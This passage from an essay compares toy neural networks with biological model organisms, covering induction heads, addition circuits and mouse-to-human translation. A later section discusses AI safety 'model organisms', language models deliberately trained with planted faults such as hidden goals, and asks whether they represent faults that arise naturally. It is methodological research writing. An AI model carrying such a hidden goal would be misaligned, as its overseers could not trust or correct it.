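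To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt removed heads of one type while sparing the top 2% of the other. They tested the models on 19 language tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads did about as much damage as removing heads at random. Removing function vector heads reduced accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, both types mattered about equally, so a researcher who studied only that model would have been wrong about the larger ones.

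Olsson and colleagues had measured in-context learning differently, by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th, to see how much the extra text helps. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, though the gap narrowed in larger models. So the earlier claim holds in part. Induction heads help language models benefit from a longer text, but they don't explain how larger models learn a task from a few examples. Researchers had called both abilities in-context learning, which made them easy to confuse.

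Some heads may do both jobs, and an experiment that spares the other type can't show which job makes such a head important. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads without sparing any, it did more damage than removing random heads. That could mean most of the damage came from losing the heads that do both jobs.

An experiment on a finished model also can't show what the model needed while it was learning. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Accuracy on the tasks started to rise around when the induction heads appeared. Many function vector heads had high induction scores early in training that later fell, but no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is an early, simpler stage of the function vector mechanism. If so, the induction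 heads found in small networks may be a necessary step towards few-shot learning, even though the finished large models hardly rely on them. To test this, someone would have to prevent induction heads from forming during training and see whether function vector heads still developed.

Another way to defend the original claim is to broaden the definition of an induction head. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) extends it to heads in a 24-layer language model that respond to relationships between words as well as to literal repetition. These heads may well matter for in-context learning, but the two-layer networks provide little evidence that they do, because the induction heads found in those networks copied tokens.

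In this case, the small networks gave researchers a good description of what to look for, and researchers found heads that fit it in much larger models. But the findings from small networks didn't justify the belief that those heads explain few-shot learning, and that belief appears to be mostly false for larger models.

### Addition

Before anyone looked inside a language model to see how it adds, studies of two toy networks had suggested different answers. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied added modulo 113 by placing numbers on circles. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to add ordinary numbers of several digits. It processed the digits in parallel streams and used different algorithms for different digit positions. Both networks were one-layer transformers that could add, so a researcher couldn't tell from that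 alone which was the better guide to a language model.

Llama 3.1 reads each whole number up to 999 as a single token, so it receives no separate digits to process in streams. Gemma 2 reads every digit as its own token. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) point out that a model like Gemma must do something extra to combine the digits. They studied three models that read each number involved as a single token: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. Their accuracies on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 were 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively.

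The models' activations suggested that they represent a number by its position on several circles and along a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalised helix. For a number $a$, it consists of $a$ itself and the pairs

$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

$T$ is the period, the distance after which the position on the circle repeats. Four circles and a line take nine numbers to describe, whereas GPT-J's activations at each token position are a list of 4,096.

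The researchers tested whether the model uses these nine numbers by giving GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and then replacing the activations for that number. Inserting the real activations for the right number raised the score of the right answer by 8.34 at the most effective layer. Inserting only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21. A general-purpose summary of the activations, also nine numbers long, raised it by 6.13, and a fitted polynomial by only 3.09. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, which makes it unlikely that the helix is just flexible enough to fit anything.

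The periods differ from those in the toy network because addition modulo 113 favours no frequency, whereas ordinary text contains decimal numbers, for which the last digit and whether a number is even are both useful. When 47 and 36 are added, for example, they sit at 7 and 6 on the circle with period 10, and their sum sits at 3. On the circle with period 100, the sum sits at 83, only 3.6 degrees from both 82 and 84. The circle with period 2 clearly separates 83 from those two neighbours, because it puts odd and even numbers on opposite sides.

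Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position in the prompt. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They take this as evidence for the clock method, but they couldn't isolate the step in which the network combines the angles, which distinguishes the clock from rival methods. They also say the clock may be only one of several methods the models use. The helix was a worse summary than the general-purpose one for three of the five other tasks they tried, including multiplication by 1.5, so it probably isn't the models' entire representation of numbers.

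Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They found many neurons that each follow a simple rule, and no single algorithm in any of the models. For 226 minus 68, for example, one neuron in Llama3-8B is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. Other rules depend on whether the first number is even or on its remainder after division by a fixed number. The model produces the right answer because many rules raise that answer's score.

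Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to a rule of this type. Deleting the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the sums it should affect by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and reduced it less on other sums. They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training and found that the rules developed gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism. In the toy addition network, by contrast, memorised answers came first and disappeared later. But Nikankin and colleagues started with the version of Pythia saved at training step 23,000, the earliest that was good at arithmetic, so the model could have memorised answers before then.

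The two accounts partly describe the same thing. A neuron that is active whenever a number is even follows both a rule and a wave with period 2. Similarly, in the small networks that rearranged objects, the same weights fitted both the matrix and the coset explanations. The remaining disagreement is about whether the parts form one algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues regard circles as only part of a more complicated mechanism, and say it is unclear whether algorithms from specialised toy networks extend to large, general-purpose models.

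A third paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), traces computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another computed the last digit, and together they gave 95. The last-digit pathway resembles both toy networks, because a number's last digit is its position on the circle with period 10. To trace the computation, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's neurons with more interpretable features that reproduce its behaviour imperfectly. They got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as existence proofs. The addition example shows that a language model can add this way, but not how often language models do.

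*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), the clearest test of a prediction from toy networks, found that the prediction was wrong for Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers had already found that language models represent the months as points on a circle. The prediction, based on how small transformers add, was that a language model would answer "What month is six months after August?" by moving half-way round this circle.

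Llama instead treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by inserting the part of the model's activations that held the result of the months question into an unrelated addition prompt. Llama then tended to output 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. If it had added on a circle of twelve, that part of the activations would have been the same for 14 and 2. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, also produced different numbers.

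The timing supports the same conclusion. Llama combines the two inputs at layer 18, but the circle of months for the answer can't be found reliably at the final position until layers 22 to 25. The team found that 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, do most of the adding. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The same 28 neurons were also important for questions about months, weekdays and hours.

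This also explains some of Llama's mistakes. To find the month twenty months after October, it should add 20 and 10 to get 30, then convert 30 to June. When Llama answered months questions wrongly, inserting its activations into an addition prompt revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. Llama could often add the numbers but then failed to convert the sum to a month.

The prediction was wrong about which circle Llama uses, but Llama still represents the sum on circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The toy network was therefore a reasonable guide to how a language model might represent numbers, but a poor guide to the steps it takes with months. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, offers one explanation: a network trained only to add modulo 113 has no use for ordinary addition, while a language model needs it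 for other tasks and can reuse it here.

Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and they caution against assuming that others work the same way. To change the model's answer by moving the sum along its circles, they had to enlarge the circles to about ten times their natural size, which suggests that other parts of the model also influence the answer. Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

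Toy networks were most useful here as a source of precise hypotheses. Goodfire writes that the team wouldn't have found the mechanism without earlier work showing that language models represent numbers on circles, and that work had drawn on the modular-addition network. But a researcher who relied on the toy network without checking Llama would have been wrong about how Llama handles months.

### Results by type of claim

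| Type of claim | Superposition | Induction heads | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The structure exists | Good evidence for tokens, weaker for abstract features | Heads with the copying behaviour exist in much larger models | Circles for numbers exist in several models |
| It works the same way | Interference behaves as predicted, but its cause may differ | The copying is similar; the wiring is harder to check | Disputed, because nobody has isolated the step that combines angles |
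| It explains a behaviour | Plausible for the fall in loss with width | Partly for the benefit of longer texts, but not for few-shot learning in larger models | Partly for ordinary sums; not in the expected way for months |
| A quantity has a certain value | Exponent of 0.91 where the toy network predicted 1 | No comparable prediction | The periods are different |

Claims that a structure exists held up best in large networks, but they are also the easiest to confirm. A language model has billions of weights, and a researcher with a flexible method can often find something that resembles what she is looking for, so controls matter most for these claims. The shuffled helix is a good control, and the random transformers show what can happen without one.

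Explanations were the least reliable findings, probably because of network size. In a small network, a mechanism that could produce a behaviour probably does, because few other mechanisms are available. A larger network can contain several that could produce the same behaviour. Induction heads still exist in a model with 7 billion weights, but function vector heads contribute more to its performance on few-shot tasks. Llama represents the months in a circle, but it uses something other than that circle to add. A researcher who finds a toy network's mechanism in a large model therefore still has to remove it and compare the loss in performance with the loss from removing the alternatives.

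The two numerical results fared differently because they had different causes. The $1/m$ rule follows from the geometry of many vectors in few dimensions, which is the same in any network that packs its features together. The frequencies in the addition network were largely a matter of chance, so there was little reason to expect them in other networks.

These cases can't show how often toy findings hold in large models. Researchers choose famous findings to follow up, and they are more likely to publish when a check succeeds. Suppose that 40 out of 100 toy findings hold in language models, and that researchers publish 90% of the successes but only 30% of the failures. The literature would then contain 36 successes and 18 failures, so the published success rate would be two-thirds when the true rate is two-fifths. Feucht and colleagues had a positive result to report because they discovered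 what Llama does instead of adding on a circle of twelve. Someone who searched a language model for pentagons and found none would have much less to report.

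## How choosing and engineering the specimen limits what it shows

Selection affects which networks researchers study as well as which findings they follow up. Researchers choose a toy network because it is small, quick to train and likely to be understood, much as biologists choose animals that are small, quick to breed and easy to keep. Some AI researchers also train a network to have a particular fault, as biologists breed mice to have a disease. Both practices make research easier, but they can make the specimen unlike the systems it is meant to represent.

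### Convenience and bias

Choosing organisms for convenience biases a sample if convenient organisms tend to share other traits. In *Beyond Worms, Flies, and Mice* (1997), Jessica Bolker and Rudolf Raff argued that developmental biologists had favoured animals that develop fast and breed easily, and that these animals lack traits common in other animals. The fruit fly embryo hatches after about a day and lays out all its body segments at almost the same time, while many other insects add most of their segments one after another from the rear. A biologist looking for an insect that develops quickly was therefore likely to choose one that forms its segments in an unusual way.

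Studying a larger number of convenient species doesn't remove the bias. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 species develop fast, and that 20% of the fast ones and 80% of the others have some trait. Then 740 species have it. A biologist who studies ten of the fast ones will find it in about two and may conclude that it is rare. If she studies all 100, her estimate will be more precise, but it will still be 20% when the true figure is 74%.

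The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists twenty criteria that biologists use to choose an organism. Only two, comparative potential and translational potential, directly concern whether the results will extend to other species. Most of the others concern practical matters such as supply, cost, previous use and available methods. Public attitudes also affect the choice. Green (2024), in *Animal Models of Human Disease*, reports that scientists could defend using mice and rats more easily than cats and dogs because people already regarded rodents as pests.

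Habit can also keep an organism in use after the original reason for choosing it no longer applies. Kaplan (2025), in *Repurposing model organisms in neuroscience*, argues that neuroscientists choose animals mainly for cost, convenience and convention, and seldom for how well they represent other species. They often adopt an animal that succeeded in another field because the methods and equipment for it already exist. Kaplan concludes that many neuroscience studies provide a weak basis for extrapolation, and recommends paying more attention to how species compare and how they evolved.

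Interpretability researchers have repurposed toy networks in the same way. Modular addition attracted attention because it was a good task for studying grokking, and researchers have since used it to test whether separately trained networks learn the same mechanism. The superposition network has become a test case for methods of decomposing networks. Reusing the two networks is sensible because researchers can compare new results with what they already know, but none of the reasons for reusing them is evidence that they resemble language models.

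The evidence is mixed on whether biologists increasingly rely on a few species. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a survey of 817,239 publications in which the share using standard model organisms fell from 26–28% in the 1980s to 21–22% in the 2010s. But in the journal *Genetics*, the share of articles about other organisms had dropped to 25% by 2010, though those articles accounted for 75% of the journal's species diversity. The bias toward standard model organisms may be much worse in some fields than in others.

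### Inbreeding, uniform data and readable networks

Once biologists have chosen a species, they often inbreed it. Breeders produce an inbred mouse strain by mating brothers with sisters for at least twenty generations. In theory, each generation removes about a fifth of the remaining places where an animal's two copies of its genome differ, so fewer than 2% of the original differences remain after twenty generations. The mice in a strain are almost genetically identical, which makes experiments easier to repeat. This similarity also lets researchers transplant tumours from one mouse to another, which Green credits with greatly expanding what cancer researchers could do.

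An inbred strain can give a clear result that is true of few other animals. Suppose a drug works only in mice with one version of a gene, and 60% of wild mice have that version. The mice in an inbred strain either all have it or all lack it, so an experiment on 100 mice from one strain will suggest that the drug always works or never does. Testing one mouse from each of ten unrelated strains would give a better estimate of the true figure. Some biologists now reintroduce variation, for example by exposing laboratory mice to microbes that clean cages keep out.

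Synthetic data can have a similar effect on toy networks. In the simplest version of the superposition network, the features occur independently and are equally rare. The features of real text probably vary enormously in frequency, and many occur together, such as features for French text and French verbs. When the features are interchangeable, it isn't surprising that training arranges them in regular shapes. Researchers have also restored some variation here by making certain features rarer or making them occur in pairs, and the shapes changed.

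Toy networks have a further selection problem, because researchers want to explain them completely. This favours tasks with a neat mathematical solution, such as modular addition, since researchers are more likely to recognise a solution that mathematicians have already described. It also favours networks that turn out to be readable. Wu and colleagues could explain only about half of the networks they had trained to rearrange five objects, even though all had the same task. If tidy mechanisms are easier to explain than messy ones, researchers who generalise from the networks they can explain will overestimate how often training produces tidy mechanisms.

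Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing their tasks and training settings in advance and reporting on every network they train, including those they fail to understand. Wu and colleagues gave results for every network. Choosing in advance is harder, because it is unappealing to spend a year on a task that nobody expects to understand.

### Opposite conclusions from the same mice

Biologists have argued for decades about how well results from mice apply to people. One of the best-known disputes concerns inflammation, the body's response to injury and infection. Nearly 150 clinical trials had tested drugs to block this response in critically ill patients, and all had failed. *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (Seok, Warren and colleagues, 2013) therefore examined whether mouse and human genes respond alike.

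They used blood samples from 167 people with severe injuries, 244 with burns, and four healthy volunteers who had received a low dose of endotoxin, a bacterial substance that causes inflammation. For each condition, they compared gene activity in the people's white blood cells with gene activity in a corresponding group of mice. They looked at 4,918 genes whose activity had changed substantially in the people and that had counterparts in mice.

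In people, the changes after injury closely matched those after burns. The squared correlation, the share of the variation in one set of changes that the other accounts for, was 0.91, and 97% of the genes changed in the same direction. Between people and mice, the squared correlation was never above 0.09, and only 47% to 63% of the genes changed in the same direction, when chance alone would give 50%. The disturbance also subsided within four days in the mice but lasted one to six months or more in the patients.

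Takao and Miyakawa (2015), in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. Among the genes that had changed significantly in both species, they found that 77% to 93% changed in the same direction. The two papers also reported different measures of correlation, which makes the gap look larger than it is. A press release with the same title (Medical Xpress, 2014) gives unsquared correlations for both papers, 0.14 to 0.28 for Seok and colleagues and 0.36 to 0.59 for Takao and Miyakawa.

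A made-up example shows how both results can be correct. Suppose that 1,000 genes change in people. In mice, 800 of them don't really respond, so random variation moves half of those in the same direction as in people. The other 200 do respond, and 170 of them change in the same direction. In total, 570 of the 1,000 genes agree, or 57%, which looks close to chance. Of the 200 that respond in both species, 85% agree, so mice are a good guide only to those genes.

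The dispute is therefore partly about which genes to count, which depends on what a researcher already knows. With human data, she can pick out the genes that respond in both species and study those in mice. But if she is using mice because she has no human data, she can't tell which genes those are, and Takao and Miyakawa's figures would make her too confident.

Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues (2016), in *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research using gene set enrichment*, criticised both papers for using cut-offs to choose individual genes. They instead measured changes in whole pathways (groups of genes that work together) and included genes with small changes. The pathways that changed in one dataset predicted those that changed in another with an average score of 61% when both datasets were human and 48% when one was human and the other mouse.

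The mouse models behind that average differed widely. Mice that researchers had infected with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, or whose intestines they had punctured, scored an average of 62% against most of the human data, about as high as one group of patients scored against another. Mice that had swallowed a bacterial toxin showed no correlation with the human diseases. Weidner and colleagues picked the best models using the same data they used to score them, so the 62% may be somewhat too high, but the way researchers made the mice ill still seems to have mattered a great deal.

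Differences in genetic variety and medical treatment complicate all three analyses. *Adding robustness to rigor and reproducibility*, a 2023 paper on translational research, questions whether genetically varied people should be compared with mice from a single uniform strain. Seok and colleagues acknowledge that drugs, surgery and life support probably changed the patients' gene activity. Patients with burns and patients with other injuries receive some of the same care, so part of the similarity between them may come from treatment rather than human biology.

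### From animal experiments to approved treatments

A broader measure of animal research is how many of the treatments tested on animals eventually reach patients. Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*, combined 122 reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Of the 281 treatments whose first animal study was more than ten years old, half had reached some kind of human study, 40% had reached a randomised controlled trial, and 5% had been approved.

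The 5% figure doesn't mean that animal results were wrong 95% of the time. Half of the treatments never reached a human study, so nobody found out whether they worked in people. Others may have failed because of side effects or lack of money. Also, for 31% of the treatments that reached a human study, the first animal experiment came after the first clinical trial.

Ineichen and colleagues also report 86% "concordance" between animal and human results. For each of 62 treatments, they divided the share of human studies with positive results by the share of animal studies with positive results, and then averaged the ratios. The figure is easy to misread as agreement on 86% of treatments, but treatments that do better in animals can cancel out treatments that do better in people. For example, if one treatment succeeds in 80% of animal studies and 40% of human ones, and another shows the reverse,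 their ratios are 0.5 and 2. On the logarithmic scale that such analyses use, these average to exactly 1, or 100% concordance, although the animal results were misleading for both treatments.

The raw results for those 62 treatments are more informative. 79% of animal studies were positive, compared with 62% of all clinical studies and 50% of randomised trials. Ineichen and colleagues suspect that many animal studies and early clinical studies reported overly positive results because they lacked proper randomisation or blinding. If so, some treatments failed in people because they had never really worked in animals, not because of differences between the species.

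Poorly matched conditions are another likely cause, and they often result from convenience. Researchers tested many stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, while most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. In cardiac arrest research, the animals typically received drugs after about 9.5 minutes and the human patients after about 19.4. A drug that helps only if given early would succeed in the animals and fail in the patients, even if it acts identically in both.

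Success rates also depend on what counts as success. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a systematic review of acute-injury treatments tested on small rodents, classified 83 drugs that had gone on to clinical trials. Three were new drugs approved for the condition tested in the animals, four were successes with caveats, and 29 were approved for a different condition. The success rate is 4% if only the first group counts, 8% if the successes with caveats are included, and 43% if the approvals for other conditions are included as well.

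### What the record shows about kinship

All mice are equally related to humans, so relatedness can't explain why some mouse models of inflammation matched patients well and others didn't match them at all. Green notes that chimpanzees' protein-coding DNA overlaps with ours by about 99%, yet in the 1980s and 1990s chimpanzees that researchers had infected with HIV didn't develop the symptoms of AIDS. Biologists have since seen AIDS-like illness in wild chimpanzees infected with viruses related to HIV, so the conclusion that chimpanzees are resistant was too general.

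The philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks use the term "modeler's phylogenetic fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that related species must share the same causes. According to Green, they hold that kinship can suggest which mechanisms to look for in people but can't justify direct conclusions about people. That seems too strict for basic mechanisms. Green also reports the philosopher Marcel Weber's argument that these are often similar across species even when the abilities that depend on them differ. The genes for programmed cell death in worms and humans fit this pattern. But whether a drug cures a disease depends on many mechanisms, including how the liver breaks the drug down and how the immune system reacts, and a difference in any of them can change the outcome.

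The record of drug development is therefore a severe test of kinship, but an incomplete one because it has no control group. Measuring what kinship adds would require comparing treatments tested on close relatives with similar treatments tested on distant ones, or on no animals. Ineichen and colleagues suggest a comparison with medical devices, whose developers use far fewer animals. If only 5% of new devices reached approval too, we could infer little about animals' usefulness as models from the low rate for animal-tested treatments.

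In toy networks, it is useful to distinguish basic mechanisms from whole outcomes. Interference between features that share a few dimensions is closer to a basic mechanism, while learning a task from a few examples is an outcome that many mechanisms may contribute to. Mice share ancestors and most of their genes with us, but biologists still can't assume that a mouse will respond to a drug as we do. A shared training rule is a much weaker connection between a toy network and a language model, so it doesn't justify assuming that an explanation of a whole behaviour in the first will hold in the second.

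### Found and engineered specimens

Biologists distinguish ordinary laboratory animals from those they have altered for a purpose. A knockout is an animal in which they have disabled a gene, usually to learn what the gene normally does. A disease model is an animal that has a disease, or something like it, and researchers use it to study the disease or test treatments. Green lists engineered mouse models of several diseases, including Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, diabetes and obesity.

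AI safety researchers use "model organism" to mean a language model with a planted fault, such as a hidden goal. This is the equivalent of a disease model in biology, such as a mouse bred to get a disease. The choice of term matters because researchers can use found and engineered specimens to answer different questions. For example, they can learn how often mice get a disease by studying ordinary mice, but not by studying mice bred to get it.

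*Three types of model organism*, one of two recent taxonomies of how AI researchers use the term, divides the models by purpose. Natural models show how a fault could arise from realistic training or from a realistic change to it. Researchers train constructed models directly to have a fault, hoping to learn how a real model with that fault would behave. Worst-case models are made as difficult as possible to test whether a safety method still works.

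The other taxonomy stays closer to biology. It reserves "model organism" for models from ordinary training, the kind companies use. If researchers leave out or change part of that training to see what happens, the resulting model is a knockout. A model trained to have a chosen property is a trait model. A reader's comment on *Three types of model organism* proposed adding knockouts to its list, and the reply was that they already count as natural. The two taxonomies therefore largely agree about constructed models, but they disagree about how much researchers can change the training before a model stops being a found specimen.

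| Type | How researchers obtain it | Rough counterpart in biology | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from ordinary training | Use a model trained in the usual way | Laboratory mouse | What ordinary training produces |
| Knockout | Omit or change one part of the training | Mouse with a disabled gene | What that part of the training does |
| Constructed or trait model | Train directly for the property | Mouse engineered to have a disease | How a model with the property might behave |
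| Worst-case model | Make the fault as hard as possible to find or remove | Highly resistant bacteria for testing an antibiotic | Whether a safety method survives a hard test |

Toy networks aren't disease models, because nobody has planted a fault in them. They aren't specimens of ordinary training either, because no company would train one as a product.

### The right kind of system with the wrong cause

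Many mouse models of Alzheimer's disease carry mutated human genes that cause a rare inherited form of the disease. Most patients don't have these mutations, so a drug that counteracted them might cure the mice but do nothing for most patients, even if the mice had the same memory problems and brain deposits as patients do.

Medical researchers distinguish several kinds of validity, which Green sets out. A model has face validity if its symptoms look like the patient's, and construct validity if the same underlying causes produce them. It has predictive validity if it correctly predicts something useful, such as which drugs will work. A model can have one kind without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that researchers often choose a model for its symptoms because they don't know the causes, especially in psychiatry. They may study a single measurable trait, such as poor working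 memory, instead of reproducing schizophrenia in a rat.

An engineered language model can have the same weakness. Suppose researchers train one model to give bad medical advice, while a second gives equally bad advice because its training rewarded it for agreeing with users. Their answers might look identical, but the second model's fault comes from a general tendency to agree with users, so it would probably also affect advice about money. A remedy that worked on the first model might not work on the second. A method for detecting bad advice might also succeed on the first model only because it picks up traces of the special training.

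The first model is of the right kind in almost every obvious respect, including size, architecture, data and general ability. But its fault has a different origin from the second model's, and that origin determines whether results about the fault carry over. A toy network has nearly the opposite problem. Ordinary gradient descent produced its mechanism without anyone aiming for it, but the network differs from a language model in size, data and task.

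*Three types of model organism* suggests building several models by independent methods and checking whether they behave alike. If they do, the behaviour is less likely to be a side effect of one method. This is good advice, similar to testing a drug in several species. But all of the models would still have been deliberately trained to have the fault. If deliberate training produces a different mechanism from the one that arises by accident, the models could all behave alike and still mislead researchers about the accidental case.

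Worst-case models avoid part of this difficulty, because they don't need to resemble the real case as long as their faults are harder to find. If a method can find a fault that the model's makers hid as well as they could, it should also find one that nobody tried to hide. The argument fails if the real fault is harder to find in some way the makers didn't think of. One commenter considered it bad security practice to hope that it isn't, and the reply was that researchers need good reasons to believe their model is the harder case. Those reasons have to come from knowledge of real faults, which researchers often lack.

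Engineered models are most convincing as evidence that something is possible. If a language model with a planted fault passes a safety test, the test can miss that kind of fault, whatever its cause. Finding no fault in one model is less informative, because other models could still have one.

### What network researchers can do that biologists can't

So far the comparison has favoured biology, because mice share ancestry with humans, whereas toy networks have no such relationship to other networks. But network researchers have experimental advantages that partly make up for this, the simplest being complete access. An interpretability researcher can read every weight in a network and record every activation on any input. She can also give a small network and a large one the same input, as long as both can process it. Seok and colleagues, by contrast, had to rely on white blood cells from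 patients who were receiving different treatments, and the mix of cells in human blood differs from that in mouse blood.

A researcher can also rerun a toy network's training. To test whether weight decay caused a mechanism, she can start again from the same random weights, use the same examples in the same order, and change only the weight decay. A biologist can't raise the same mouse twice, and even genetically identical mice, the closest equivalent, differ in small ways from the womb onwards.

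Biologists can make a mouse somewhat more human by giving it human genes, cells or tissues. Green describes mice with human-like immune systems. But biologists can't replace the rest of the mouse part by part until it becomes a person. A researcher can come much closer to doing this with a toy network. She can start with independent, equally rare features, then vary how common they are, make some occur together, add attention layers, and finally train on real text. If a finding disappears at one of these steps, she has a good idea of what to investigate.

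Making a toy network more realistic one change at a time can still miss causes that work only in combination. Six possible changes allow 64 combinations, but a single sequence tests only seven, counting the starting point. For example, a mechanism might persist in a narrow network trained on real text and in a wide network trained on synthetic data, but disappear in a wide network trained on real text. The researcher can test some of the other combinations while the networks are small and need little compute.

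The greatest advantage of toy networks over model organisms may be that researchers can build intermediate networks of any size. The lineages that led to mice and humans separated more than 80 million years ago, and their ancestors are extinct. Monkeys are closer to us than mice are, but they aren't a halfway stage between the two, and they have peculiarities of their own. The addition network has about 226,000 trainable numbers, and doubling that fifteen times would give a network with more than 7 billion.

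Such a series costs less than one might think. Training cost is roughly proportional to the size of the network multiplied by the amount of training data. If the data grows in step with the network, each doubling in size makes training four times as expensive. The total cost, as a multiple of the cost of the largest network, is

$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{16}+\cdots \approx \frac{4}{3}$$

Anyone who can afford the largest network can therefore train all the smaller ones for about a third more.

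With a series of sizes, a researcher can also test her extrapolations as she goes. Before training each network, she can use the smaller ones to predict what she will find, then check how often she is right. Drug developers go from mouse to human in one or two large steps, so they discover a failed inference only after the failure has become expensive or dangerous. But correct predictions at small steps don't guarantee a correct prediction at the next one. For example, the importance of induction heads for few-shot learning faded only in the larger models.

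These advantages are weakest for the models that matter most. The companies that train the most capable language models mostly keep the weights and training details private, so outsiders can't read the weights or repeat the training. Even the companies can seldom afford to rerun their largest training runs just to change one setting. The researcher can extend her series of networks only as far as her budget allows, and has to extrapolate from those to larger models.
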